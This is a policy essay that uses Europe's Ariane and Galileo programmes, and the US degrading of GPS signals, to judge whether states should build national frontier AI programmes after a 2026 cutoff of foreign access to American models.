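# What Galileo and Ariane show about national frontier AI programmes

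## Why states build what they could buy

Governments sometimes pay to build a technology at home that they could buy from another country, or even use for free. Europe has done this twice in space. In the 1960s, a group of European governments decided that their space programmes needed guaranteed access to orbit, and that decision led to the Ariane rockets, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025). In 1999, the European Union started Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, although the American Global Positioning System (GPS) was already free to use worldwide. *Galileo, the Long Road to European Autonomy* (Venet and Nardon, 2010) describes the aim as "strategic independence".

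Several governments now want frontier AI models for a similar reason. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and nearly all the organisations able to train one (frontier developers) are American or Chinese. Governments' desire for these models grew in June 2026, when the US government cut foreign users off from the American company Anthropic's two most powerful models. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some people had already called the power to cut off access a "kill switch".

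In all these cases, a state, or a firm under its laws, supplies something that others depend on. It says it will keep doing so, but the others can't be sure, because a government can change its mind in a war and can't bind the next government. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on who gets to use frontier AI, concludes from the history of GPS that such assurances are "never fully credible", even between allies. Denial here means that a supplier state refuses, restricts or withdraws a service that others depend on. An independence programme is a publicly backed effort to build a capability at home mainly because a foreign supplier could withhold it.

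A supplier can cut off its allies without hostile intent. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, argues that America's allies lost access in June 2026 as "mere collateral damage" of a domestic policy fight, and that their reaction barely figured in the decision. If so, good relations with the supplier help less than one might hope. Consensus Drift's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* assumes that Washington cannot promise never to cut allies off, and calls instead for clear rules about when it would.

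### Three services and where each can stop

A satellite navigation system is a group of satellites whose timed signals let a receiver compute its position. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own place in orbit. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of one microsecond puts that distance off by about 300 metres, which is why the satellites carry atomic clocks. The receiver has only a cheap quartz clock, so it must solve for its own clock error as well as its longitude, latitude and altitude. Each satellite provides one equation, so solving for these four unknowns takes at least four satellites (ESA, 2026).

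A supplier of satellite navigation has power over its users because it controls the broadcast. It can falsify the time or orbit data, or encrypt the signal so that only chosen receivers can read it. Jamming also works, because the signals are very faint when they reach the ground; ESA compares them to car headlights seen from the other end of Europe. The supplier cannot easily deny an open signal to a single customer, because receivers only listen, so denial affects everyone, or everyone in an area.

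A launcher is a rocket that puts satellites into orbit. According to ESA's *What is a launcher?*, it has to climb about 150 kilometres and reach more than 7.9 kilometres per second. A launch supplier can refuse service at any moment up to lift-off but not afterwards, because the satellite stays in orbit even if the relationship breaks down.

A foreign supplier can refuse a launch at the last moment, as happened to OneWeb, a British satellite internet company. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, 36 of its satellites were waiting to fly on a Russian Soyuz rocket that was already on the pad. The Russian space agency, Roscosmos, said it would not launch the rocket unless the British government gave up its 45% stake in OneWeb, and it demanded a guarantee that the satellites would not be used for military purposes. The government refused to sell, and OneWeb's board suspended launches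 from the site (Meyer, 2022, *Russia’s Ukraine invasion is killing its space business*). Within three weeks, Fortune (2022) reported, OneWeb had turned for help to SpaceX, even though SpaceX runs a competing satellite internet service.

Frontier AI has more places where a supplier can intervene. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers pre-train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it for particular uses in post-training. The finished model still needs chips to answer each question, and the newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, need more of them. Most customers never hold a copy of the model and instead send requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents. But if a model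 is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the developer's consent.

A supplier state can block the supply of chips before training starts, or it can order a developer to stop answering foreign requests, which takes effect at once. It can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, though it can stop the next one from being released. A downloaded model is also of little use without hardware to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for its Kimi K3. Computing power is the scarce resource, and *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It concludes that middle powers (states or blocs with economic weight but no frontier developer of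 their own) must choose between "dependency and weakness" if they have neither frontier models nor the hardware to train them.

### Selective Availability

Throughout the 1990s the United States deliberately gave civilians, including its own, a worse GPS signal than it gave its armed forces, a practice called Selective Availability. *Letter from the Editor*, which Leick wrote when the practice ended, explains that the operators altered the orbit data that the satellites broadcast and "dithered" the satellite clocks. A receiver calculates distance from the signal's travel time, so a clock error of a tenth of a microsecond produces a distance error of 30 metres.

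President Clinton ended the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals on the night of 1 May 2000. Until then, a driver's navigation system could be off by a block or two. The official forecast, in *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, was that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20. At a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, with better equipment than a motorist had, the radius containing 95% of computed positions fell from 45.0 metres on 1 May to 6.3 metres on 3 May. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares this to going from knowing that you are somewhere in a football stadium to knowing which yard marker you are standing on.

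Civilians had found a way to correct the degraded GPS signal. A ground station at a precisely known position can measure the current GPS error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. By 2000, 34 countries had radio beacons that did this, giving an accuracy of one to three metres, which was better than the undegraded civilian signal. The beacons were cheap compared with launching satellites, but they were useless without a GPS signal to correct, so their users still depended on GPS.

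The United States gave up less when it stopped degrading GPS signals in 2000 than the accuracy figures suggest. Announcing the change in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said the country had shown it could deny the signals region by region. Selective Availability, the older method, could only be applied to the whole world at once, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability*. Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense who briefed reporters that day, said the military would not stop degrading the signal until it had another way to keep it from an enemy, and that the old method could go once tests had proved the new one. In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing* (2000), he also reassured Europeans that if the United States had to block GPS over the Balkans, "somebody in Berlin or Frankfort,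 or in Athens, will not have a problem."

A European defence ministry could read that sentence both as a promise that the damage would be local and as confirmation that an American chain of command ending at the White House would decide how large an area counted as local. Money described the talks with allies before the announcement as more of a notification, though he added that none had objected.

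He called turning the feature off "essentially a software fix", and a government can reverse a software fix overnight. Seven years later, in September 2007, the United States made a stronger promise by deciding to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) presented this as a commitment to users worldwide. This promise is harder to break because doing so would take new hardware. But it covered only global degradation of the signal, and the United States could still deny the signal in particular regions.

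### What would count as success

An independence programme spends a lot of public money and can affect people well outside the country that pays, so it should be judged on more than whether it delivered the capability. For rockets, satellites and AI models alike, it also matters whether the programme led others to race, and whether having one more producer made agreement on shared risks easier or harder.

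Capability can be judged by four measures that often give different results. One is whether the system works well enough for users to rely on it. Another is whether it arrived on time, since each year of delay leaves the state at risk of being denied access, as it feared. Galileo shows how much the results on these two measures can differ. In 2000 the European Commission expected full service in 2008, according to Lembke's *The Politics of Galileo* (2001), but by 2010, Venet and Nardon reported, the date had moved to 2016.

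Whether a national system matches the leader's is a separate question from whether it protects against denial. A fallback can be worse than the foreign product and still be useful if access to that product is cut off. Even an excellent system can leave its owner exposed if another country controls some other part of the chain. In April 2022 a Russian Soyuz rocket was due to launch two Galileo satellites from Europe's own spaceport in French Guiana, but Russia withdrew its staff over sanctions. The European commissioner in charge said this did not threaten Galileo, but a programme meant to end dependence on the United States had been relying on Russia for a launch.

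Racing is a useful term only if it is defined narrowly, as giving up safety or caution to reach a capability before a rival. Lembke writes that in the 1990s "a race developed for market share and strategic independence" in satellite navigation, but such competition counts as racing only if someone gave up safety or caution to win. On this measure, a programme succeeds if neither its builders nor the rivals who reacted to it made that trade. This is hard to establish because developers rarely disclose such compromises, and because the programme has to be compared with a world in which it never existed.

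Safety coordination is agreement between developers or states on limits, tests, information sharing or pauses that reduce a shared risk. A newcomer succeeds here if it leaves such agreement no harder to reach and keep than before, and preferably easier. It could make agreement harder, because one more party has to consent and could later defect. It could also help, because a state with nothing to restrain has little to offer in a negotiation about restraint, and building something may get it included in the talks.

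### Is frontier AI like GPS?

Woodward and Rogoyski draw the parallel most directly. In their account, the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years and kept the ability to deny it afterwards, and the possibility of denial was enough to make others build their own systems. These were Galileo in Europe, BeiDou in China and a restored GLONASS in Russia, which together cost tens of billions of dollars. They expect the same of AI, but worse, because the models belong to private firms that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

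In both cases, the first tool of denial also affected domestic users. Selective Availability degraded GPS for American drivers along with everyone else because it had no regional setting. The June 2026 order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The history only partly supports the parallel, though. Russia already had its own global system, GLONASS, in the 1990s, so it is a poor example of a dependent customer driven to build. In Europe, Lembke finds mixed motives. France, Italy and Spain talked about strategic independence, while Germany, the Netherlands and Britain made a more commercial case. Air traffic planners wanted more capacity, and the space industry wanted a big project. Lembke even reports that Europe had limited its ambitions because it believed the American military would keep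 GPS to itself. Interest grew once civilians could use the signal and wars broke out near Europe's borders. Fear of being denied access was clearly one motive, but Woodward and Rogoyski's view that it was enough on its own seems doubtful.

Private ownership can also benefit foreign customers. Anthropic and its competitors earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong commercial reason to keep those customers. The provider of a free signal such as GPS never had that reason. Woodward and Rogoyski concede this but answer that a government order overrode the commercial incentive in June 2026, though they acknowledge that this is a single case.

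They also discuss a precedent that points the other way. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and the controls failed because people could copy the software at almost no cost. If AI models spread like that, a state could save its money and wait. They reply that controls that fail slowly still harm a country that is locked out for months while capabilities are growing fast.

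The most important difference between Galileo and a national AI programme is probably that the AI frontier keeps moving. A second navigation system that fixes a position to within a few metres keeps its value when GPS improves, since a ship or a delivery van needs no more than that. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold every year since 2020. The computing needed to reach any fixed level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a determined state "can always build last year's model." Whether last year's model is worth having is disputed. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* argues that it mostly isn't, because in markets where a slight edge brings enormous rewards, "the second mover earns nothing." A strategy published by Lawfare would settle for less than the frontier and spend the money on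 shared computing, good data and people who know how to train models, so that the ability exists at home.

Woodward and Rogoyski are closer to the second view. They call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", and advise states without a frontier developer to hold open-weight models on domestic hardware and negotiate for access to the rest. They use Galileo chiefly to warn suppliers that denying access can lead states to build their own systems, and do not recommend that anyone copy it in AI. They say little about racing or agreement between developers. The analogy is weakest there, because a further frontier developer might make the existing ones more dangerous, whereas a second set of navigation satellites does not have that effect on the first. The space record should be used to judge, as far as possible, whether a system that trails the leader gives real protection to the state that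 builds it, and how building it affects everyone else.

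## From the failed Europa rocket to Ariane 4

Europe's first attempt at its own launcher never put a satellite into orbit. It began with Blue Streak, a missile that Britain had cancelled as a weapon in 1960. Britain offered the rocket to its neighbours as the first stage of a civilian launcher, which would keep British engineers in work and share the cost. In 1962, as Sebesta recounts in *Choosing its own way*, governments signed the treaties for two Western European space organisations. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) would build the rocket, and the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) scientific satellites.

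Britain supplied Europa's first stage, France the second, West Germany the third and Italy the test satellites. Each government chose and supervised its own firms. ELDO's secretariat could hold meetings about how the pieces fitted together, but it had no prime contractor and could not order a national firm to change a design.

Blue Streak flew well on its own from 1964. The failures began when flights used working upper stages, and nobody was responsible for making the whole rocket work. In 1967 the French stage failed to ignite on one flight and failed to separate on the next. The German stage failed in 1968 and again in 1969. In June 1970 all three stages finally fired, but the fairing that protected the satellite did not come off, and the satellite fell short of orbit.

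Britain had lost interest by then. As early as 1966 it warned that Europa would be out of date and too expensive by the end of the decade, and European estimates put the cost at about twice that of an American rocket. Tony Benn, the minister of technology, complained that people seemed to excuse the project from economic tests because it was European. Britain and Italy pulled out in 1969, according to daviddarling.info, and France and West Germany paid 90% of the cost of an improved version, Europa 2. It flew once, on 5 November 1971, from the new French launch base at Kourou in French Guiana. *Europa 2*, a history page by the French space agency CNES, traces the loss to a fault in the unit that measured the rocket's motion. The engines shut down after 150 seconds, and the first stage, Blue Streak, exploded, although it had the best record of any part of the rocket.

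### Did the United States refuse to launch Symphonie?

France and West Germany had planned to launch Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites they were building together, on Europa 2. In the usual story, they had to turn to the Americans for a launch, the Americans would not let them use the satellites commercially, and Europe resolved never to be in that position again. Dubois introduces Symphonie in *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis* with the line "Europe learned about sovereign access to space the hard way." According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract with NASA allowed only experimental and humanitarian uses.

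What happened depended on Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to run a single worldwide system of communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment. At the start, the American member, a private company called Comsat, held 61% of the votes, and the European members together held 30%. American industry also got most of the work. By about 1971 the United States was providing 52% of Intelsat's capital and receiving 92% of its spending.

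The most detailed account of the launch question is van Fenema's legal history, *The International Trade in Launch Services* (1999), which draws on archival studies by the historians John Krige, Arturo Russo and Lorenza Sebesta. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a policy of not launching commercial communications satellites for other countries except as part of the Intelsat system. This was close to a flat refusal, but the US government soon softened it. It worried that France would put its effort into nuclear missiles if Europe got no help, and in 1966 it offered rockets, parts and advice to ELDO. In July 1967 it revised the policy, accepting that regional satellite systems would come and trying to tie them to Intelsat.

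Symphonie's directors tested the new policy in 1968 by asking NASA for two launches. In October, NASA replied that it would launch the satellites for a fee if the two sides could agree that the project was experimental. The directors took this to mean that NASA would not launch anything they might later run as a business.

Europe's ability to launch a commercial system on an American rocket then depended on a voting rule. Intelsat's new agreements required a regional system to be technically compatible with Intelsat and not to do it significant economic harm, and the assembly of members would give its opinion on both. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that the United States would launch a European system unless two thirds of the assembly opposed it. In February 1971 it wrote instead that two thirds would have to be in favour. If all 77 members voted, Europe would have needed 26 of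 them not to object under the first letter, and 52 to vote in favour under the second. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change.

President Nixon's launch policy of October 1972 kept the link to Intelsat. It offered launches for peaceful purposes in general, but promised to launch international communications satellites only if Intelsat had recommended the system. American officials stressed other clauses that left room for exceptions, but van Fenema thinks the policy "basically told Europe to accept U.S. conditions or look for launch vehicles elsewhere."

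Symphonie had no rocket after Europa 2 failed. The Soviet Union did not object to launching it but could not do so before 1976. The United States could offer a 1975 launch, and the governments reached an agreement in June 1974. France and West Germany confirmed that the satellites were experimental, but the agreement let them turn Symphonie into a regular service later if they followed Intelsat's decisions. The common claim that the agreement banned commercial use outright is therefore too strong. The satellites went up from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975.

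The United States would not promise launches for a competitor to Intelsat without the consent of Intelsat's members, and it made that consent harder to get while the talks continued. It never flatly refused to launch Symphonie, but its position may have been almost as bad as a refusal for a European government planning a satellite business ten years ahead.

The dates also fit the usual story poorly. European ministers agreed to build Ariane in July 1973, eleven months before the Symphonie agreement, so the terms of that agreement can't have caused the decision, though the exchanges of 1968 to 1972 could have. André Lebeau, a former president of CNES, later wrote that Ariane would never have won approval if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions. This is one participant's guess about what would have happened, but it's plausible because the decision was in doubt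 until the last moment.

Europe had other reasons to build Ariane. *Europeanization of Space* (Venditti, 2019) places the rocket in a decade when economic crises, Vietnam and Watergate had shaken European confidence in American leadership. A conference paper, *Ariane* (1985), lists European pride, sound business reasons and the American plan to stop making conventional rockets. American launch policy seems to have tipped a decision that was already close.

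### The bargain of July 1973

Only France and Belgium had backed a European launcher throughout. Britain still preferred to buy American launches, and Italy cared mainly about contracts for its own firms. West Germany had lost interest after Europa 2 and wanted to work with NASA on Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the reusable Space Shuttle NASA was developing.

Even the supporters of independence limited what they would pay for it. In 1971 ESRO's members agreed to prefer European launchers as long as they cost no more than 125% of the price of a comparable foreign one. The limit would no longer apply if the United States refused a launch.

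The ministers settled their differences by trading. Each of the three largest countries got the project it wanted, paid more than half its cost, and put smaller sums into the other two. West Germany got Spacelab, France got Ariane, and Britain got Marots, an experimental satellite for communicating with ships, which eight member states and Norway supported, according to ESA. France agreed to pay a little over 60% of Ariane's development cost and most of any large overrun. West Germany paid about 20%, Belgium about 5%, and several other countries shared the rest. The ministers also agreed to merge ELDO and ESRO into a single European Space Agency.

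France led because it had the most to build on. It had put its own satellite into orbit in 1965, the third country to do so, and it owned the launch base at Kourou. Its presidents, first de Gaulle and then Pompidou, also wanted independence from the United States and were prepared to pay for it. But France could not afford the rocket alone, and it wanted partners who would bring satellites to launch as well as money.

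The engineers chose a design that didn't need a technological breakthrough. Ariane's first stage came from the design for Europa-3B, a planned successor to Europa 2 that ELDO never built, and other parts drew on Diamant, France's small national launcher. A simple rocket was easier to defend to ministers who remembered ELDO's overruns. The small third stage, which burned liquid hydrogen, was the most demanding part and caused three of Ariane's four failures in the 1980s.

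The partners also needed a reason to keep paying, and the European Space Agency's rule of geographical return gave them one. Under this rule, a member state's firms receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the state pays in. Suppose four states fund a rocket costing €1,000 million. State A pays €600 million, B pays €200 million, and C and D pay €100 million each. The agency keeps €100 million for its own costs and spends €900 million on contracts. A's firms should then get about €540 million, B's €180 million, and C's and D's €90 million each. If C's firms win only €72 million, they have 8% of the contract value although C paid 10% of the cost. C's return is then 0.8, and the agency has to direct more work to C's firms.

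The drawback is that a contract may not go to the cheapest firm. Say C's firms charge €90 million for the fuel tanks and a firm in B would make them for €70 million. Choosing the firm in B would save €20 million, but C's government might then withdraw its €100 million. The rule raises the cost of building a rocket but makes it easier to fund, which was the harder problem in 1973.

Europa had also shared out work by country, so that alone can't explain why it failed and Ariane succeeded. The biggest difference was probably that the agency put CNES in charge of managing Ariane, and CNES could settle arguments between firms in different countries. The French government, which was paying most of the bill, had good reason to want those arguments settled.

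### Competing with the Shuttle

Ariane first flew in December 1979. By March 1984 it had succeeded on six of eight missions, according to The Press' *Shuttle ‘unfair’ to Europeans* (1984). That is a poor record by later standards, but Ariane had arrived just as the United States was giving up its own conventional rockets.

Nixon had approved the Shuttle in January 1972, and NASA had to show that it would pay its way. Van Fenema explains that this was possible only if the Shuttle carried almost everything, including the satellites that then flew on Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets. The government planned to stop buying those rockets once the Shuttle was ready. After years of delay, the Shuttle first flew in 1981, and President Reagan declared it operational in July 1982. The Space Launch Policy Working Group, which advised the American government, reported that the phase-out of the older rockets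 had begun and that private firms were interested in taking them over. Few firms did so, and Garcia writes in *Heaven or Hell*, a study of the American launch industry, that most companies thought it unwise to compete with a subsidised Shuttle.

This left a gap for Arianespace, the company set up to sell Ariane launches. In May 1984 it launched an American satellite on the first flight it ran itself. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Price wars reach celestial heights* that the company then had orders for 28 satellites and reservations for 19 more, together worth about $800 million. By 1985, Garcia writes, Arianespace had 41 launches on order, nearly half of them for customers outside Europe.

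Both competitors had help from taxpayers. When Intelsat chose the Shuttle for two launches because it was cheaper, Arianespace blamed American subsidies, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *French space firm charges unfair advantage for US space industry*. The Press reported Arianespace's claim that a Shuttle flight cost $275 million, while NASA charged at most $20 million to carry a satellite of the size Intelsat was buying. Comparing these figures exaggerates the subsidy, because a Shuttle could carry several satellites at once, but NASA was not charging the full cost.

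### The trade complaint of 1984

The formal complaint against Arianespace came from Transpace Carriers, a small American company that had signed an agreement with NASA to take over and sell the Delta rocket. In May 1984, two days after Arianespace's first commercial flight, Transpace petitioned the US Trade Representative under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law lets the president retaliate against unreasonable foreign practices that burden American commerce. Transpace asked for a ban on Arianespace's marketing in the United States and for sanctions on goods and services from the countries backing it.

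Transpace objected mainly to Arianespace's prices. The member states of the European Space Agency paid 25% to 33% more per launch than foreign customers, who in effect got a discount of 20% to 25%. Arianespace's president had more or less admitted this in 1982, when he said that European customers were paying extra "to help us balance a bit this subsidy", meaning the Shuttle's. Transpace replied that its Delta was the rocket really being harmed, since it had no such subsidy. It also alleged that CNES provided the launch base and staff too cheaply, and that someone was subsidising customers' insurance.

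The Trade Representative investigated for a year and, van Fenema reports, confirmed that foreigners paid less and found that Arianespace was not covering its full costs, which Arianespace disputed. But the Trade Representative noted that firms often discount heavily to enter a market. The fee for the launch base was arbitrary and below full cost, but the American government also charged private rocket firms less than full cost for its own launch sites. The Trade Representative found no evidence of subsidised insurance. European governments gave Arianespace preference for their own satellites, and the American government launched its satellites almost exclusively on American rockets.

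In July 1985 Reagan rejected the complaint. No international standard for fair launch prices existed, so his officials had compared European practice with American practice and found too little difference to justify sanctions. The Europeans had helped bring about this comparison by refusing to take part in the investigation unless they received information about Shuttle prices. A finding against Arianespace would have been hard to reconcile with NASA's own pricing.

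Section 301 investigations rarely ended in outright rejection. In *Defining Unreasonableness in International Trade*, Hansen counts 58 investigations between 1975 and early 1987. Three ended in a negative finding, three in retaliation, and nearly half in a settlement or some other satisfactory response from the foreign government. Reagan did suggest that the United States might later seek an international understanding on launch prices. The case is therefore a small piece of evidence that a new producer can bring about talks on common rules, although these rules would have concerned trade and not safety.

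The American government's more forceful reaction was to keep the Shuttle cheap. In August 1985, soon after rejecting the complaint, Reagan set the price of a Shuttle launch at $74 million. NASA had wanted a price low enough to keep its customers, while the Department of Transportation had wanted one high enough to give private rocket firms a chance. Van Fenema cites one researcher's interviews with officials, which suggest that foreign competition was the main factor in the decision. If so, a price meant to counter Ariane did the most harm to the American firms best placed to compete with it, such as Transpace.

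### Challenger and Ariane 4

On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle Challenger exploded, killing its crew of seven, and the fleet stayed on the ground for more than two and a half years. In August, Reagan took the Shuttle out of the commercial market almost entirely. Forty-four companies then held agreements for Shuttle launches, and NASA's new schedule, which ran to 1994, had room for only 20 of the commercial payloads. Many of the satellites could not fly on another rocket without costly changes. The United States had been phasing out its older rockets, and a year later no American satellite company had got a firm date or a fixed price from an American launch provider.

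Arianespace could not take over these customers straight away. Its rocket failed on 31 May 1986 with an Intelsat satellite aboard, and the company did not launch again for well over a year. The falling dollar also hurt it. A launch that had cost a customer about $23 million in 1985 cost $42 million by June 1987, according to a newspaper report from that month, *Soviet Union competitor for satellite contracts*. But customers had few alternatives, and American rocket makers needed years to return to the market.

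Ariane owed its success more to the American decision to rely on the Shuttle than to the Challenger accident. Its 1985 order book predated the accident, and in a mid-1980s paper Strand wrote that NASA and Arianespace shared the market almost equally and that Ariane might reach two thirds. If the United States had kept its Delta and Atlas lines fully open to commercial customers, Ariane would have faced established competitors from its first flight, and the loss of one Shuttle would not have left so many satellites without a launcher.

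The case that racing against Ariane made NASA less careful is weak. Pressure to fly often was part of the Shuttle's troubles, and the commission that investigated the accident told NASA to set a flight rate that its resources could support. Ariane may have added to the pressure by competing for the customers who were supposed to fill those flights. But the pressure was older than Ariane. NASA's early plans had assumed 50 to 60 flights a year, and the promise that the Shuttle would pay for itself dated from 1972, before Europe had agreed to build a rival.

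Ariane 4 first flew in June 1988. Its payload included the first satellite of PanAmSat, an American company set up to compete with Intelsat (Arianespace, 2005). Ministers had approved Ariane fifteen years earlier, partly because the United States would not promise to launch Intelsat's competitors.

Ariane 4 flew 116 times before it retired in 2003 and failed three times, a success rate of 97%. It could carry one large satellite or two smaller ones, so customers could share the cost of a flight. Garcia estimated in the early 1990s that Arianespace could launch 12 to 16 commercial satellites a year, against 7 to 12 for the two American companies combined. Arianespace won roughly half of the world's commercial launches in that decade. Ariane 4 was about as successful as an independence programme can be, measured by whether users could rely on it.

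Governments had paid to develop Ariane and went on covering part of the cost of the launch base, so it did not pay for itself in the ordinary sense. But foreign customers made it cheaper for Europe to have its own rocket. Of the 28 satellites that Arianespace had under firm contract in April 1985, six belonged to the European Space Agency, ten to other European customers, and twelve to customers from the United States and elsewhere. Those twelve helped the company to order six or seven rockets a year, which lowered the cost of each. Europe's guaranteed access to space had come to depend partly on customers who were free to leave, and many did when SpaceX later offered them a cheaper rocket.

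## Ariane 6 and the loss of independent launch

Ariane 5 exploded on its first flight in June 1996 but became one of the most reliable rockets in the world. For much of its career it was arguably the leading commercial launcher, according to The Space Review's *A crisis and an opportunity for European space access*. It also lost money. ESA paid Arianespace subsidies to operate it, and CNES put new capital into the company in 2004 and 2010.

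By 2014 SpaceX was competing for Ariane's customers with a cheaper rocket, the Falcon 9, and European governments had to decide what would replace Ariane 5. That June, the manufacturers Airbus and Safran presented their proposal, Ariane 6, on the lawn of the French president's residence. ESA had by then spent 18 months on its own preliminary design. In December it dropped that design and adopted the manufacturers' concept, according to European Spaceflight's *Falcon 9 Galileo Launch Highlights Ariane 6 Failure*.

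In *La politique des lanceurs spatiaux* (2019), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, describes Ariane 6 as a compromise between governments and industry. The rocket had to guarantee launches for European governments, give every paying country its share of the work, and be cheap enough to sell commercially without operating subsidies.

The savings were to come largely from volume. Ariane 6 flies with either two or four solid-fuel boosters, and Vega C, a smaller Italian-led rocket, uses the same booster, so manufacturers could build one design in large numbers. CNES's *Ariane 6* gives the planned rate as 11 launches a year, roughly double what Ariane 5 had managed. The manufacturers aimed to cut the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit by 40%, from €20,000 to about €12,000.

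Ariane's main commercial business was launching large communications satellites into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one spot on the Earth. Worldwide orders for launches to that orbit had been above 20 a year, but they fell below 10 in the three years before the court's report. That drop would have hurt Ariane 6 even without competition from reusable rockets.

### The argument against reuse

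A rocket's first stage separates a few minutes into the flight and normally falls into the sea. SpaceX wanted to land it and fly it again. To do this, the stage must save fuel for the landing, so the rocket can carry less, and engineers have to inspect and repair the stage between flights. ESA had studied reusable rockets since the late 1980s. But according to the Cour des comptes, the Europeans did not believe in reuse in 2014, and chose technology they had already mastered so that they could have a rocket by 2020.

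They had a respectable economic argument, because reuse recovers its development cost quickly only if a rocket flies often. Suppose a factory costs €200 million a year to keep open, plus €20 million for each first stage it builds. At five flights a year, throwing the stages away costs €300 million. If each stage can fly ten times and needs €5 million of repairs per flight, the annual bill falls to €235 million, made up of €200 million for the factory, €10 million for half a new stage and €25 million for repairs. If the reusable version costs €2 billion to develop, saving €65 million a year recovers that in about 31 years. At 50 flights a year, the saving is €650 million and recovery takes about three years.

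At five flights a year, the factory in this example builds one first stage every two years, which is hardly enough to keep a skilled workforce. The French armed forces minister raised this problem in her published reply to the court, writing that industry needed a minimum level of production to keep its skills and that reuse had to make economic sense in a European market smaller than the American one. The same design offices and factories produce Ariane and France's nuclear ballistic missiles, so she also wanted a careful study of what would happen to the missile industry if civilian rockets gave up solid-fuel boosters.

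SpaceX made up for the small launch market by becoming its own biggest customer. It built the internet network Starlink, which now accounts for about two thirds of all active satellites, according to the Belfer Center's *Europe’s Falcon Moment*. Launching and replacing thousands of satellites gave Falcon 9 the flight rate that reuse needed, and the rocket now flies roughly every three days. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, dated the technical and commercial success of reuse to 2017. The European sceptics had judged existing demand about right, but they had not expected a launch company to create new demand itself.

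The Cour des comptes noted that the US government paid SpaceX far more than market prices for its launches, which let the company charge commercial customers less. SpaceX also built its rocket in large numbers on one site, with one type of engine. The court treated this as a separate gamble from reuse, and Europe could have copied it without developing a reusable rocket.

### The audit court's warning

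In February 2019, more than a year before Ariane 6's planned first flight, the Cour des comptes called the rocket only a transitional response to SpaceX. It warned of a serious risk that Ariane 6 would not stay competitive, even if it arrived on time. The rocket was designed to compete with SpaceX as it was in 2014, and SpaceX had kept improving since then. The court wanted any new public money to go first to innovation, not to covering operating losses. It also asked governments to order launches several years ahead and to loosen the work-sharing rule known as geographical return.

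The heads of Arianespace and of ArianeGroup, which builds the rocket, replied that Ariane 6 was still Europe's best answer. They promised to prepare for reuse "if" it proved suited to the missions Ariane could win. The French Sénat's *Lanceurs spatiaux*, published that November, recommended betting on reuse at once. Schaefer's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem* (2026) reports that European leaders have since admitted that choosing a traditional design was a mistake.

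The court was mostly worried about price, but delays became the more immediate problem, even though the cautious design was meant to prevent them.

### How Europe ran out of rockets

At the start of 2022, Europe had three kinds of rocket at its base in French Guiana. Ariane 5 carried large satellites, the Russian Soyuz carried medium-sized ones, and the Vega family carried small ones. Europe planned for Ariane 6 to start flying before Ariane 5 retired, just as Ariane 5 had overlapped with Ariane 4.

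Europe lost Soyuz first, when Russia withdrew from French Guiana in February 2022. The withdrawal left the Galileo satellites and several ESA science missions without a launcher.

In December 2022 the second Vega C launch failed, destroying two commercial imaging satellites. Investigators traced the failure to a flawed carbon part in the nozzle of the second-stage motor. Avio, the Italian company in charge, found a new supplier and test-fired the motor on 28 June 2023. Forty seconds into the 97-second test, the pressure dropped, apparently for a different reason than in the December failure. Vega C did not fly again until late 2024. The older Vega could still launch, but most of the satellites waiting to launch needed the more powerful Vega C.

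The last Ariane 5 took off on 5 July 2023 with a German government satellite and a French military one. In October 2022, ESA had still expected Ariane 6 to fly by the end of 2023, but in August 2023 it moved the date to mid-2024. Ariane 6 first flew on 9 July 2024, about four years late and a year and four days after the last Ariane 5.

That first flight was a test, and the upper stage failed to make its last burn. Ariane 6 did not fly its second mission, which carried a French spy satellite, until March 2025, according to The Space Review's *The long recovery from a launcher crisis* (2025). For a government with a large satellite to launch, the gap was closer to 20 months than to the year people usually mention.

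New rockets are often this late. The American Vulcan, also due in 2020, and Japan's H3 were both years late, and the H3 failed on its first flight. But Europe had begun retiring Ariane 5 long before, assuming that its successor would be ready and that Soyuz would be available in the meantime. Ariane 6's delay, Ariane 5's retirement and the loss of Soyuz would each have been manageable alone.

### Galileo on an American rocket

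ESA first went to SpaceX for Euclid, a €1.4 billion space telescope that was to fly on Soyuz. Its project manager feared having to store it for two years or more. ESA and SpaceX began talks in May 2022 and finalised a contract in late January 2023. Falcon 9 launched the telescope on 1 July, four days before the last Ariane 5 flight. ESA's head of science projects said his team had squeezed three years of work into five months. He found the American export controls "painful" but workable. Industry sources told The Space Review that ESA paid slightly more than Falcon 9's list price, which was then $67 million.

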